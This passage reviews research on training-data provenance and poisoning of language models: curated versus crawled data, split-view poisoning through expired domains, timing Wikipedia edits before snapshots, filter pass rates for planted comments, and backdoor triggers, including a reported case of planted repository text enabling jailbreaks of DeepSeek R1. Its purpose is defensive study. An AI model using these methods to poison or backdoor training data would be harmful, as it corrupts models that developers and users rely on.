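An approval list lets people review sources instead of individual documents, which are far more numerous. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and wikis. They accepted only text that was out of copyright or had an open licence. A program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with Creative Commons markers. People then inspected the 1,000 websites with the most text and kept those that applied such a licence to all their content. The team also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. Each chosen channel contributed roughly 550 videos on average, so nobody had to listen to all 470,000 hours of recordings to decide what to include.

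The team rejected some collections, such as the research catalogue OpenAlex, because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. This check on provenance concerns permission to use the text, and an openly licensed page can still be false. The approved sources also include Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and volunteer wikis, where members of the public write the content, so approving these sites means trusting whatever controls they have on their contributors. The team still filtered the collection for language, offensive text and duplicates.

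Kandpal and colleagues tested their filtered dataset, the Common Pile, by training small models of the same design on it and on several other datasets. FineWeb, which comes from an open crawl, gave the best scores on most tests. The Common Pile did best on two tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge but clearly worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. The team suspects that the Common Pile has too little text relevant to everyday reasoning, such as personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports. People often publish this kind of text on their own websites, which an approval list is likely to leave out.

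In a larger experiment, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of this data. It scored higher than models of the same size and training length on more than half of the benchmarks. Those models were from 2023 and 2024, and developers were already training on far more text. To train another model on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Olmo 3 used almost three times as many tokens as that second model, so a developer who accepts only openly licensed text would soon run short.

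Hand-picked sources don't necessarily improve a well-filtered crawl. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training mix with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the average score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest of the mix was a lightly filtered crawl, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest was their best-filtered crawl.

For some smaller languages, hand-picked sources supply more text than automated crawling. Katz and colleagues built a Yiddish collection of 915 million words from nine sources, while mC4's Yiddish part had about 300 million words, even counting the Hebrew and machine-translated text in it. Scanned books from the Yiddish Book Center supplied 79% of the new collection. Two discussion forums supplied another 19%, so members of the public still wrote a substantial part of it.

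The team used the collection to continue training a version of Llama 3.1, which then did better on Yiddish tasks than general-purpose models of similar size. That comparison can't separate the effect of cleaner text from that of more Yiddish text. The approach depended on a large printed literature and an archive that had digitised it, which many languages lack. Books also add older language, though the forums and news sites partly make up for this.

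Keeping an approved collection up to date takes repeated work. The Common Pile dates from late 2024, and its creators warn that licences may have changed since. A crawler can collect new pages every month, but someone has to recheck the licences and sources on an approval list.

### Choosing every example

The best-known case for fine-tuning on a tiny hand-picked set is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They wrote some themselves and selected most of the others from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it a style of answering.

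Later work supports a weaker version of this claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that performance on tasks such as mathematics kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model a pleasant way of answering, but more examples would further improve its reasoning. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set has about two million.

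A very small set does make control easier. One person could read a set of 1,000 examples, at 300 words each, in 20 hours. The 30 or so poisoned examples required by Souly and colleagues' equation would make up 3% of the set, and a careful reader would have a good chance of noticing some of them. About the same number would be far easier to miss in a much larger set.

### Which approach lets in less contamination

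Most comparisons between crawled and selected data measure the quality of the resulting model. Model quality is a poor indicator of contamination, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one, as Hu and colleagues' benchmark results showed. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It audited datasets in Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker labelled 100 random examples from each dataset, using Kreutzer and colleagues' categories. The last column below is the usable share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

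| Dataset | Method | Examples | Usable in sample | Implied usable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | Automatic | 8,725,803 | 1% | 87,000 |
| HPLT 3.0 | Automatic | 1,608,399 | 12% | 193,000 |
| Glot500 | Automatic | 342,156 | 45% | 154,000 |
| WikiMatrix (with Italian) | Automatic | 11,596 | 25% | 2,900 |
| Piötòst | Hand-cleaned part of WikiMatrix | 5,306 | 83% | 4,400 |
| Minecraft translations (with Italian) | Volunteers | 7,145 | 72% | 5,100 |
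| OLDI Seed (with Italian) | Curated translations | 6,193 | 100% | 6,200 |

In the audit, between 1% and 45% of pairs were usable in nine of the ten automatically collected samples. The tenth, from a set of only 346 sentence pairs, was 88% usable. The six curated samples ranged from 72% to 100%. With samples of 100, each percentage could easily be off by several points, which is probably part of why Piötòst appears to contain more usable pairs than the larger dataset it came from. But sampling error can't explain the overall gap between the automatically collected and curated samples.

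The large automatic collections still appear to contain far more good Lombard text than the curated ones. But Signoroni and Rychlý argue that without an automatic way to separate good examples from noise, a corpus like HPLT 3.0 is practically unusable. The curated sets mostly contain Western varieties of Lombard, and OLDI Seed, the cleanest of them, has no text in the Eastern spelling systems. People who select data by hand remove errors, but they can also leave out whole groups of speakers.

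Kreutzer and colleagues' audit contains a similar comparison. ParaCrawl collects translations from selected websites, while CCAligned draws on the open crawl. With each language counted equally, 76% of ParaCrawl lines were correct, compared with 29% of CCAligned lines. Pornographic text made up 0.6% of ParaCrawl lines and 5.3% of CCAligned lines. However, ParaCrawl covers far fewer languages, most of them European, so its task was easier.

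Only 24% of the lines in WikiMatrix were correct in the same audit, although all its text came from Wikipedia. Software had paired sentences that looked like translations of each other but often described different facts. Choosing a reputable source therefore doesn't protect a dataset from errors that the developer's software introduces later.

These audits compare accidental contamination, and none measures how much planted text gets into each kind of dataset. The poisoning experiments by Graf and colleagues covered only crawled pages. A fair comparison would place similar text in a crawled source and an approved one, then measure how much from each source reached the final training set.

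Hand-picked data may be harder to poison. Carlini and colleagues note that poison in a curated dataset, unlike poison in an uncurated one, often has to look harmless to human annotators. But if people have approved only the source, the individual texts may go unread.

Reading a sample can't settle whether a large dataset contains planted documents. If 250 planted documents sit among the roughly 155 million in a dataset of 260 billion tokens, a sample of 100 has about a one in 6,000 chance of containing any of them. For an even chance of seeing one, a person would have to read about 430,000 documents. That would take around 18 working years, and the reader would still have to recognise the planted document as bad.

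## Keeping unreviewed changes out of downloads and snapshots

A source can change after someone checks it and before a developer copies it. Carlini and colleagues (released 2023, published 2024) examined two ways this can happen. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an address can change owners after the dataset's makers check it. Others come from snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, and a snapshot can include an edit that a volunteer removes minutes later.

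### Addresses that change hands

LAION-400M, like LAION-5B, is a list of image addresses with captions. It has about 400 million entries. Such datasets usually don't include the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright.

People lease website names, or domains, rather than owning them permanently. If the holder stops renewing the lease, anyone else can take over the domain and decide what its addresses return. The new holder can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can replace every image at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address.

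The team looked up every domain in ten image datasets twice in 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They worked out how much of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Minimum controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
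| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

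The first three datasets together make up LAION-5B. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but the team found that $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it was released. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

The team estimated that, at July 2023 prices, $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for a year, or about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Far fewer could be enough to affect a model. The team replaced images in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. With 1,000 replacements per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabelled the chosen picture for six of the ten targets. An attacker couldn't just use the 1,000 cheapest images, because the replacements needed suitable captions, but the domains still cost less than $1,000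 in total.

People also still download these old lists. The team leased six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and looked for visitors who requested nearly all of that dataset's images on those domains. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, because this count leaves out anyone who split the work between several computers or wanted only part of a dataset.

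### The search for a real attack

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. They had the original images for CC-3M, and among its domains with more than ten images, only one met both conditions. A speculator now held it, and the site returned an advertisement in place of every image. Using a stricter comparison, they found two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the lease lapse and then renewed it.

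LAION-400M was harder to search because nobody had kept the original image files. The team compared numerical summaries of the images instead, and found that about 183 million of them, nearly half the dataset, had changed noticeably by August 2022. The team checked a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains hosting changed images, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. The check covered only about one domain in a thousand, so it could easily have missed an attack that used a handful of domains. It also can't rule out attacks after the method became public.

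### Checking downloads against a hash

The dataset's makers can close this gap by downloading each image when they select it and publishing its cryptographic hash beside the address and caption. A user's download program later fetches the file at that address, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. The program discards the file unless the hashes match, which shows that the user has exactly the file that the makers had.

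This check blocks every replaced image, but it also rejects many good ones, because websites often crop, resize or re-save their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original hash. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. The team had found no attack in this dataset, so as far as anyone knows, nearly all of these rejections would be mistakes. For comparison, an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least about 2,600 of the dataset's images.

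Another kind of hash, called a perceptual hash, changes little when an image changes little. A picture would still pass after its website had resized it, so users would lose far less data. Perceptual hashes work well against accidental changes, and COYO-700M includes one for that purpose. But researchers have shown that people can deliberately alter an image while keeping its perceptual hash close to that of a different image. An attacker could therefore make a poisoned image that passes, so a perceptual hash isn't a safe substitute where deliberate tampering is a concern.

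Dataset makers can also avoid the problem by storing the images themselves, if they have the right to. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that stores images believed to be out of copyright. Its maintainers pay for the storage and downloads. If they distributed only a list of addresses, those costs would fall on the original websites, many of which are run by public institutions. When the maintainers have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million other public-domain pictures. A dataset like LAION-5B couldn't do this because most photographs on the web are under copyright.

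### Who uses the hash check

Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had hashes before the study, but most people weren't using them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset, and only one of the six could check the hashes. For PubFig, users had to run a separate program to do the check.

After the team contacted the maintainers, six more datasets published hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. VGG Face still had none, and COYO-700M had only its perceptual hash. The team also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION chose to make the hashes for LAION-400M optional too. The team says this is because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

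Three more datasets (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) appeared after the team first released its findings, and none included hashes. The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it doesn't expose a flaw in them. The team agreed, but replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked those protections.

More recent projects still tend to check only whether a download worked. *Theia* (2026) needed 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that its makers distribute as a list of addresses. Its download program rejects incomplete files and error pages disguised as images, and replaces dead links with others from the list. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 images from the cleaned version of LAION-5B after confirming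 that each address was valid and responded. A domain taken over by an attacker would pass both checks, because it would respond normally and return a complete image. Both were small research projects and unlikely targets.

Hashes also can't reveal changes made before they were computed. LAION computed its hashes a year after releasing LAION-5B, so if an image changed during that year, its hash matches the changed version.

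### Edits that a snapshot catches too early

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages, according to Carlini and colleagues, and instead provides snapshots of the whole site. According to *HelloFresh* (2024), users later reversed around 300,000 (4%) of the roughly 7 million edits made in January 2024, including some of their own. *WPTokens* (2026) reports a similar rate for French Wikipedia, where 5.3% of the 153.6 million article revisions made between 2001 and April 2026 were later reversed. Many of the reversed edits were honest mistakes or disagreements rather than vandalism.

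A vandal who edits at a random time will rarely get the change into a snapshot, because volunteers usually remove it first. But someone who knows roughly when the snapshot will reach a page can edit it just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

To find out how long bad edits last, the team examined 18 months of English Wikipedia's history, up to June 2022. They searched for comments that editors typically leave when they undo an edit, and assumed that each referred to the edit just before it. Half of the undone edits lasted less than about five minutes, roughly a third lasted more than an hour, and a tenth lasted more than a day. The average was 2.5 hours, far above the median because a few edits lasted so long.

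Beginners' edits seem to last longer before someone reverses them. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) followed newcomers' first edits and found about 11,300 that other editors reversed within 48 hours. Half of those stayed up for more than 105 minutes. The study counted separately the edits that newcomers undid themselves, typically after one minute. If the earlier measurement included many of these self-reversals, it would make Wikipedia's volunteers look faster than they are. Beginners' mistakes may also be harder to notice than obvious vandalism.

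Using the reversal times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed harmful edits to English Wikipedia would have ended up in a snapshot. This figure makes more sense as each edit's chance of success than as the share of articles an attacker could have poisoned, which is how they describe it. Poisoning that share would require editing every article, and limits on editing speed and bans would stop anyone long before then. At 6.5% per edit, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned articles in the snapshot would have to make about 3,800 edits, all of them public.

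The team never tested the estimate by editing Wikipedia, which they considered unethical, so it depends on several assumptions. They used cautious values for the timing and allowed only one attempt per article, both of which make the figure too low, but they used hindsight to choose the best moment to edit, which makes it too high. The reversal times come only from edits that somebody eventually noticed. A harmful edit that nobody noticed would be in every later snapshot, however badly the attacker had timed it.

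The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found a median of 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of these languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. The team probably missed some reversals, because the comments that mark them differ between languages and none of the team were active Wikipedia editors. These results matter because models for other languages often depend more on Wikipedia. An early multilingual version of Google's BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

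### Random order and holding periods

Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences. The first is to copy the articles in a random order, spread over 24 hours, so that nobody can tell when the snapshot will reach a particular page. Suppose a harmful edit stays up for the average of 2.5 hours. The snapshot catches it only if it copies the page during those 2.5 hours, so the share of articles protected is:

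protected share = 1 − (average time to reversal / length of the snapshot) = 1 − 2.5/24

This comes to about 90%, and the team gives 89.5%. The remaining 10% can't be compared with the 6.5% for Wikipedia with no defence, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, while the 10% is an average that depends mostly on the few edits that last a long time. The chance that an edit lasting five minutes is in the snapshot would fall to about 0.3%.

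The 89.5% figure may be slightly too high. If a tenth of bad edits last more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average duration, and the other 90% add something too, so the true average is probably more than 2.5 hours. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gives up after one reversal, but someone with many accounts (Sybil accounts) could keep restoring the edit until the snapshot was taken.

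The second defence is to delay publishing each snapshot. Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators had made in the meantime. It would ignore later changes from everyone else, so that an attacker couldn't use the waiting period to delete good text or undo a correction. Readers would still see each edit immediately, unlike on a wiki where a moderator has to approve edits first.

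By the team's figures, moderators would reverse 50% of harmful edits during a five-minute hold and 90% during a one-day hold, so the share left in the snapshot would fall from 50% to 10%. An attacker who needed 250 articles would have to make 2,500 edits instead of 500. The longer hold helps, but stopping some attacks would require removing 99.99% or more of harmful edits.

Waiting a day is a short delay for a snapshot that comes out once a month. Most of the work would be deciding whose corrections to trust and writing the software to apply them. Using random order as well would add only a little protection, because both defences are weak against the same long-lasting edits. These edits are most likely on quiet articles and in languages with few moderators. A longer hold would catch more of them, though each extra day would probably catch fewer than the one before.

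### Changes at Wikipedia since 2023

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the study came out. It has since rebuilt its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes producing the files from a stored table of page history so that engineers can guarantee a certain level of service. Its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the decision to publish the new files and recommends them as more stable. Neither document mentions random order or a holding period.

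The same decision reduced the snapshots from two a month to one. This halves an attacker's opportunities, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the latest snapshot for longer. The 6.5% estimate describes the old system, so it may not hold for the new files. However, an engineer said in the discussion that there were no plans to stop the old system producing one widely used file, which contains the current text of the articles.

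Developers can set their own holding period. The new files include each page's full history, so a developer could take the latest version of each article that had lasted at least a day, or a week, without anyone reversing it. This would exclude some good recent edits, but a training set that will be used for a year or more can probably do without them.

The Foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, provides other information that developers could use to decide which edits to accept. It supplies each article with the editor's experience and status, any restrictions on who may edit the page, and a program's estimate of the chance that someone will reverse the latest edit. Wikimedia Enterprise's *New API Features April 2023* (2023) suggests that customers could wait for a later version if the current one doesn't meet their standards. The service now offers regular snapshots to anyone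 with a free account.

These estimates can be high even for small edits by experienced editors. In the service's own example, an editor with 1,632 previous edits was trying to simplify one table cell in the article on the 2024 Olympics, and the program gave the edit a 72% chance of reversal. Filtering by type of editor would be cruder still. In the data behind *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023), which cover 47 languages, about 28% of edits by people without accounts were reversed, compared with 8% of edits by all editors. Rejecting everyone without an account would therefore discard more than twice as many accepted edits as reversed ones. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says the information isn't a filter or a judgement of which edits are good. The customer has to choose the cut-off.

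Some companies' crawlers also read the live site, despite the rules, and would pick up whatever was on the page at that moment. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains that automated visitors are hard to tell apart because anyone can give a false name. The Foundation asks heavy users to switch to the Enterprise service, mainly to protect the site's equipment. Developers who switch also get the information about each edit, but those who keep crawling don't benefit from a better snapshot.

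### Common Crawl and content that was bad from the start

Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so the stored copy can't change between the crawl and a developer's download. But nobody reviews the pages before or after the crawl. A holding period only works if somebody is likely to correct the page while the snapshot waits, and most websites have no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteers. The pages also have no earlier approved version to be compared with. Carlini and colleagues suggested accepting a caption for an image only if it appeared with that image on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. They left the details to future work, and the idea would exclude anything that appears in only one place, including most original writing.

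Common Crawl was still an open route for poisoned text in 2026. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of public poisoning tools from the web addresses that serve it into Common Crawl, the source of widely used training sets such as FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The study found that the tools' users disagree on whether this works, with 11 online discussions claiming that such text gets past the filters on training data and 16 predicting that the filters would remove it. The text is already poisoned when it goes online, so it would pass a hash check and a delay wouldn't change it. The same is true of planted comments like those Graf and colleagues simulated.

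The abuse images in LAION-5B were also there from the beginning. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes them to indiscriminate collection. If LAION had published a hash for every image on the first day, users could have confirmed that their copies matched the originals, but the illegal images would have passed the same check.

Both defences also depend on honest maintainers. Anyone who can alter a dataset's list can change an address and its hash together, and the check will pass. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each list, so users can confirm that everyone received the same version. This would expose a maintainer who gave one user a different list, but not one who gave everyone the same bad list. Signed records can protect files inside a developer's organisation in a similar way.

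A holding period also fails if a moderator sees the edit and does not object. An attacker could make a series of small changes that each look reasonable to a person but together affect what a model learns. Even honest edits can cause this problem. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) studied how long articles keep citing scientific papers after journals retract them. Such a citation looks like any other unless the editor knows about the retraction, so Wikipedia has a program, RetractionBot, that adds a warning. A one-day hold would not help if the journal retracted the paper years after somebody cited it.

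## Automated filters before training

The software that filters a crawl before training is the main remaining control on text that was already bad when it went online. Developers built it mainly to remove junk such as menus, spam and pages in the wrong language, so it tends to catch planted text only when that text resembles junk.

### What each stage removes

Developers arrange the stages in slightly different orders, but text extraction usually comes early. A downloaded page is largely layout code, menus and links, and an extraction program tries to keep only the main text. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), an early program called JusText did this by measuring the density of very common words such as "the" and "of", which are frequent in sentences but rare in menus. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a German academic collection that started with 1.88 billion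 saved pages and lost 58% of them because extraction failed or produced too little text. Its developers also set the extraction program to leave out readers' comments.

A blocklist removes every page from websites that somebody has already identified as spam or pornography. It doesn't remove a comment planted on a respectable site.

Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Many developers still use versions of the rules written for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) says the repetition rule is based on the observation that very repetitive text often carries little information. In that study's crawl data, 45.3% of the tokens remained after applying the repetition rule alone, and 13% remained after applying a fuller set of rules. Filters that discard this much of a crawl will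 also remove some planted text, even if they can't distinguish it from other text.

Language identification uses a small classifier to guess each page's language, so that the developer can keep only the languages it wants. It also removes some nonsense text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the DCLM dataset's filters on text from Iocaine, a tool that feeds generated nonsense to crawlers. Language identification removed 93.9% of the text and the Gopher rules removed the rest, so none reached the quality classifier. When the researchers tested that classifier directly on the same text, it passed 89.7%.

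Duplicate removal compares documents with one another. An exact check keeps one copy of any texts whose hashes match. This cut the German collection from 786 million documents to 111 million. Other checks look for near-copies. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates mainly because a model learns less from each further repeat of a text. Removing duplicates also hinders anyone who publishes one document in thousands of places. But a comment is only a small part of a page, and in tests by Graf and colleagues, a duplicate filter did not change how many planted comments got through.

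The quality classifier, trained on examples of good text, scores the remaining text. Developers don't always apply it the same way to every kind of text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection set minimum scores for general English pages and for science and engineering pages. It removed code pages only if they had a low score and also broke a rule, and it used no classifier on mathematics.

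Some research gives developers a reason to drop the older rules. *Blu-WERP* cites a finding from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset that not applying these rules to pages a classifier has approved yields more data without making the model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. But these studies measured model performance, not how much planted text got in. In the Iocaine test, the early stages, which take little compute, stopped text that the classifier would mostly have kept.

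Some developers finish by having a language model review the documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) explains that rules can't reliably spot an incoherent story or an argument that contradicts itself. Its pipeline scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any that falls below the minimum on even one. This reduced the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also scores factual accuracy, using fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. That could catch well-written lies that the earlier stages miss, but only where the reviewing model has already learned the relevant facts, so it would have trouble judging a false claim about a new product.

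### How many planted comments get through

Graf and colleagues measured what the Olmo 3 filters, up to and including the quality classifier, do to planted comments. They replaced the existing comments on saved pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the filters. They tested posting comments only on private copies of comment software such as WordPress, which runs on 85.2% of the pages with comment systems.

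| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Blocklist and rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Together, the last three stages passed 5.5% of planted comments, which is not significantly below the 7.2% for natural ones. The filters removed most pages with comments, whatever the comments said. The English-language filter, for example, mostly removes pages in other languages. Without that stage, the pass rate would be about 14% if the other two stages worked equally well on English pages.

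The team also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate didn't rise significantly. One likely reason is that the filters score a whole page, and a 37-word comment usually changes that score very little. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping filters secret so that attackers can't practise against them, but secrecy may matter less for comments than for pages that an attacker writes in full.

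Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used to pretrain Olmo 3. The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents that remain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that planted comments could reach about twice as many documents as Wikipedia supplies.

Leaving duplicates aside, Olmo 3's filters kept roughly 5% of all crawled documents, close to the 5.5% they kept of pages with planted comments. Pages where an attacker could plant a comment would therefore make up about 2.4% of the finished web data, more than 30 times Wikipedia's share. An attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach that figure. Counting only pages that accept comments without an account lowers it to about 0.6%, still several times Wikipedia's share. Few attackers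 could poison more than a small part of either the comment pages or Wikipedia.

A developer could reduce the risk by dropping comments during extraction, as the makers of the German collection did. Graf and colleagues suggest this but don't measure how well it works. Dropping comments would also remove a lot of honest discussion. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments with more suspicion. The German collection keeps the information needed for this comparison by linking versions of a page found at the same address.

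### Advertisements and rewriting

Common Crawl misses advertisements because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load them, but some other crawlers do. Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with a program that runs scripts as a browser does. Most advertising slots filled, but 75.9% of the units loaded in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. About two thirds of it was Google's suggested search topics and the rest was stray code. The result covers only advertisements placed automatically, not sponsored articles that a publisher has approved.

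Rewriting pages with another model removed random characters but left most false product claims. In documents that paired harmful answers with a trigger, the harmful content remained after rewriting in 70.0% of cases, but the trigger remained in only 6.7%. Rewriting might therefore prevent a backdoor that depends on a rare string but leave the harmful text in the data. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably remain more often.

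### What remains after fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning can weaken the effect of planted comments that reach the pretraining data. Graf and colleagues measured this in five small models, using comments that favoured one of two competing names, such as Boeing over Airbus. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted name than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the rise in this preference, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

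| Parameters | Rise after pretraining | Rise after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Pretraining gave every model about the same bias, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The planted text in these runs imitated a conversation with a chatbot, which a filter could easily look for. When the team removed the labels that marked who was speaking, the largest model showed no bias after fine-tuning. When less text was planted, the larger models picked up more bias in pretraining than the smallest. With 0.001% of tokens planted, the preference rose by 11.2 points in the largest model and 3.0 in the smallest.

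Commercial models are far larger than any of these, and the trend may not continue.

### When filters recognise planted text

Filters can work very well on incoherent poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. They add generated texts that teach the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although that response appears nowhere in the training data. Planting less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and the models' benchmark scores hardly changed. But the texts were strings of mostly unrelated words and word fragments, and a quality classifier from Nvidia rated all of them low quality.

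That is a recall of 100%, though Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how much ordinary text the classifier would also have rejected. They didn't try to make the texts look natural, and they expect that further work could make the texts harder to spot.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on poisoned examples that read well. Their attacker contributes ordinary-looking mathematics examples that make the fine-tuned model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 100 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,140, the share of training questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.44%.

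The team compared filters using the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of removed items that are actually bad):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a filter can't do well by removing everything or by removing only one obvious case. The best filter scored 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. It caught about 39 of the 100 bad examples and wrongly removed about 66 good ones. This score somewhat overstates how well the filter would work in practice, because the team set it to flag 2% of the examples knowing that about 2% were bad, which a real developer wouldn't know.

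Catching 39 of the poisoned examples might hardly have weakened the attack. This filter would have left about 61, and in several of the team's tests, 50 poisoned examples worked about as well as 100.

A language model acting as a judge did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.024. The team used it to check whether each example suited the task, answered the request, was safe and respected privacy. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than the share in the whole set, so removing examples at random would have worked about as well. Each poisoned example was a reasonable question or answer when read alone, so these criteria gave no grounds for flagging it.

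Filters also did little to separate sound documents from defective ones in a test using output from Poison Fountain, the project that tries to corrupt AI training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* audited 158 of its text documents and found defects in 69.6% of them. The filters used to build FineWeb kept only 27 documents, and 23 of those (85.2%) were defective. With so few documents, the higher defect rate may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the filters kept sound documents at a higher rate than defective ones.

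Researchers have also built filters to find poisoned data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for captioned images. It looks for patterns shared by many examples, because a set of poisoned examples has to push the model in a common direction. The filter suppressed attacks in 19 test configurations without needing the amount of poisoned data as an input, and it kept substantially more clean data than some other filters. But it can also remove good examples from a dataset that has no poison in it, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

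Banerjee and Aarne describe an apparent failure outside the laboratory. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so outsiders can't confirm how the text got in or which filters it passed.

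### Looking for 250 documents among 260 million

In Furukawa and Oprea's test, about one example in 50 was bad, but planted documents in a pretraining set could be far rarer. Suppose a dataset has 260 million documents and 250 of them are planted, since 250 were enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the filter has a recall of 99% and a false rejection rate of 0.1%, which is much better than anything in the crowdsourcing study.

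| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | about 248 | about 2 |
| Good | about 260,000 | about 259.7 million |

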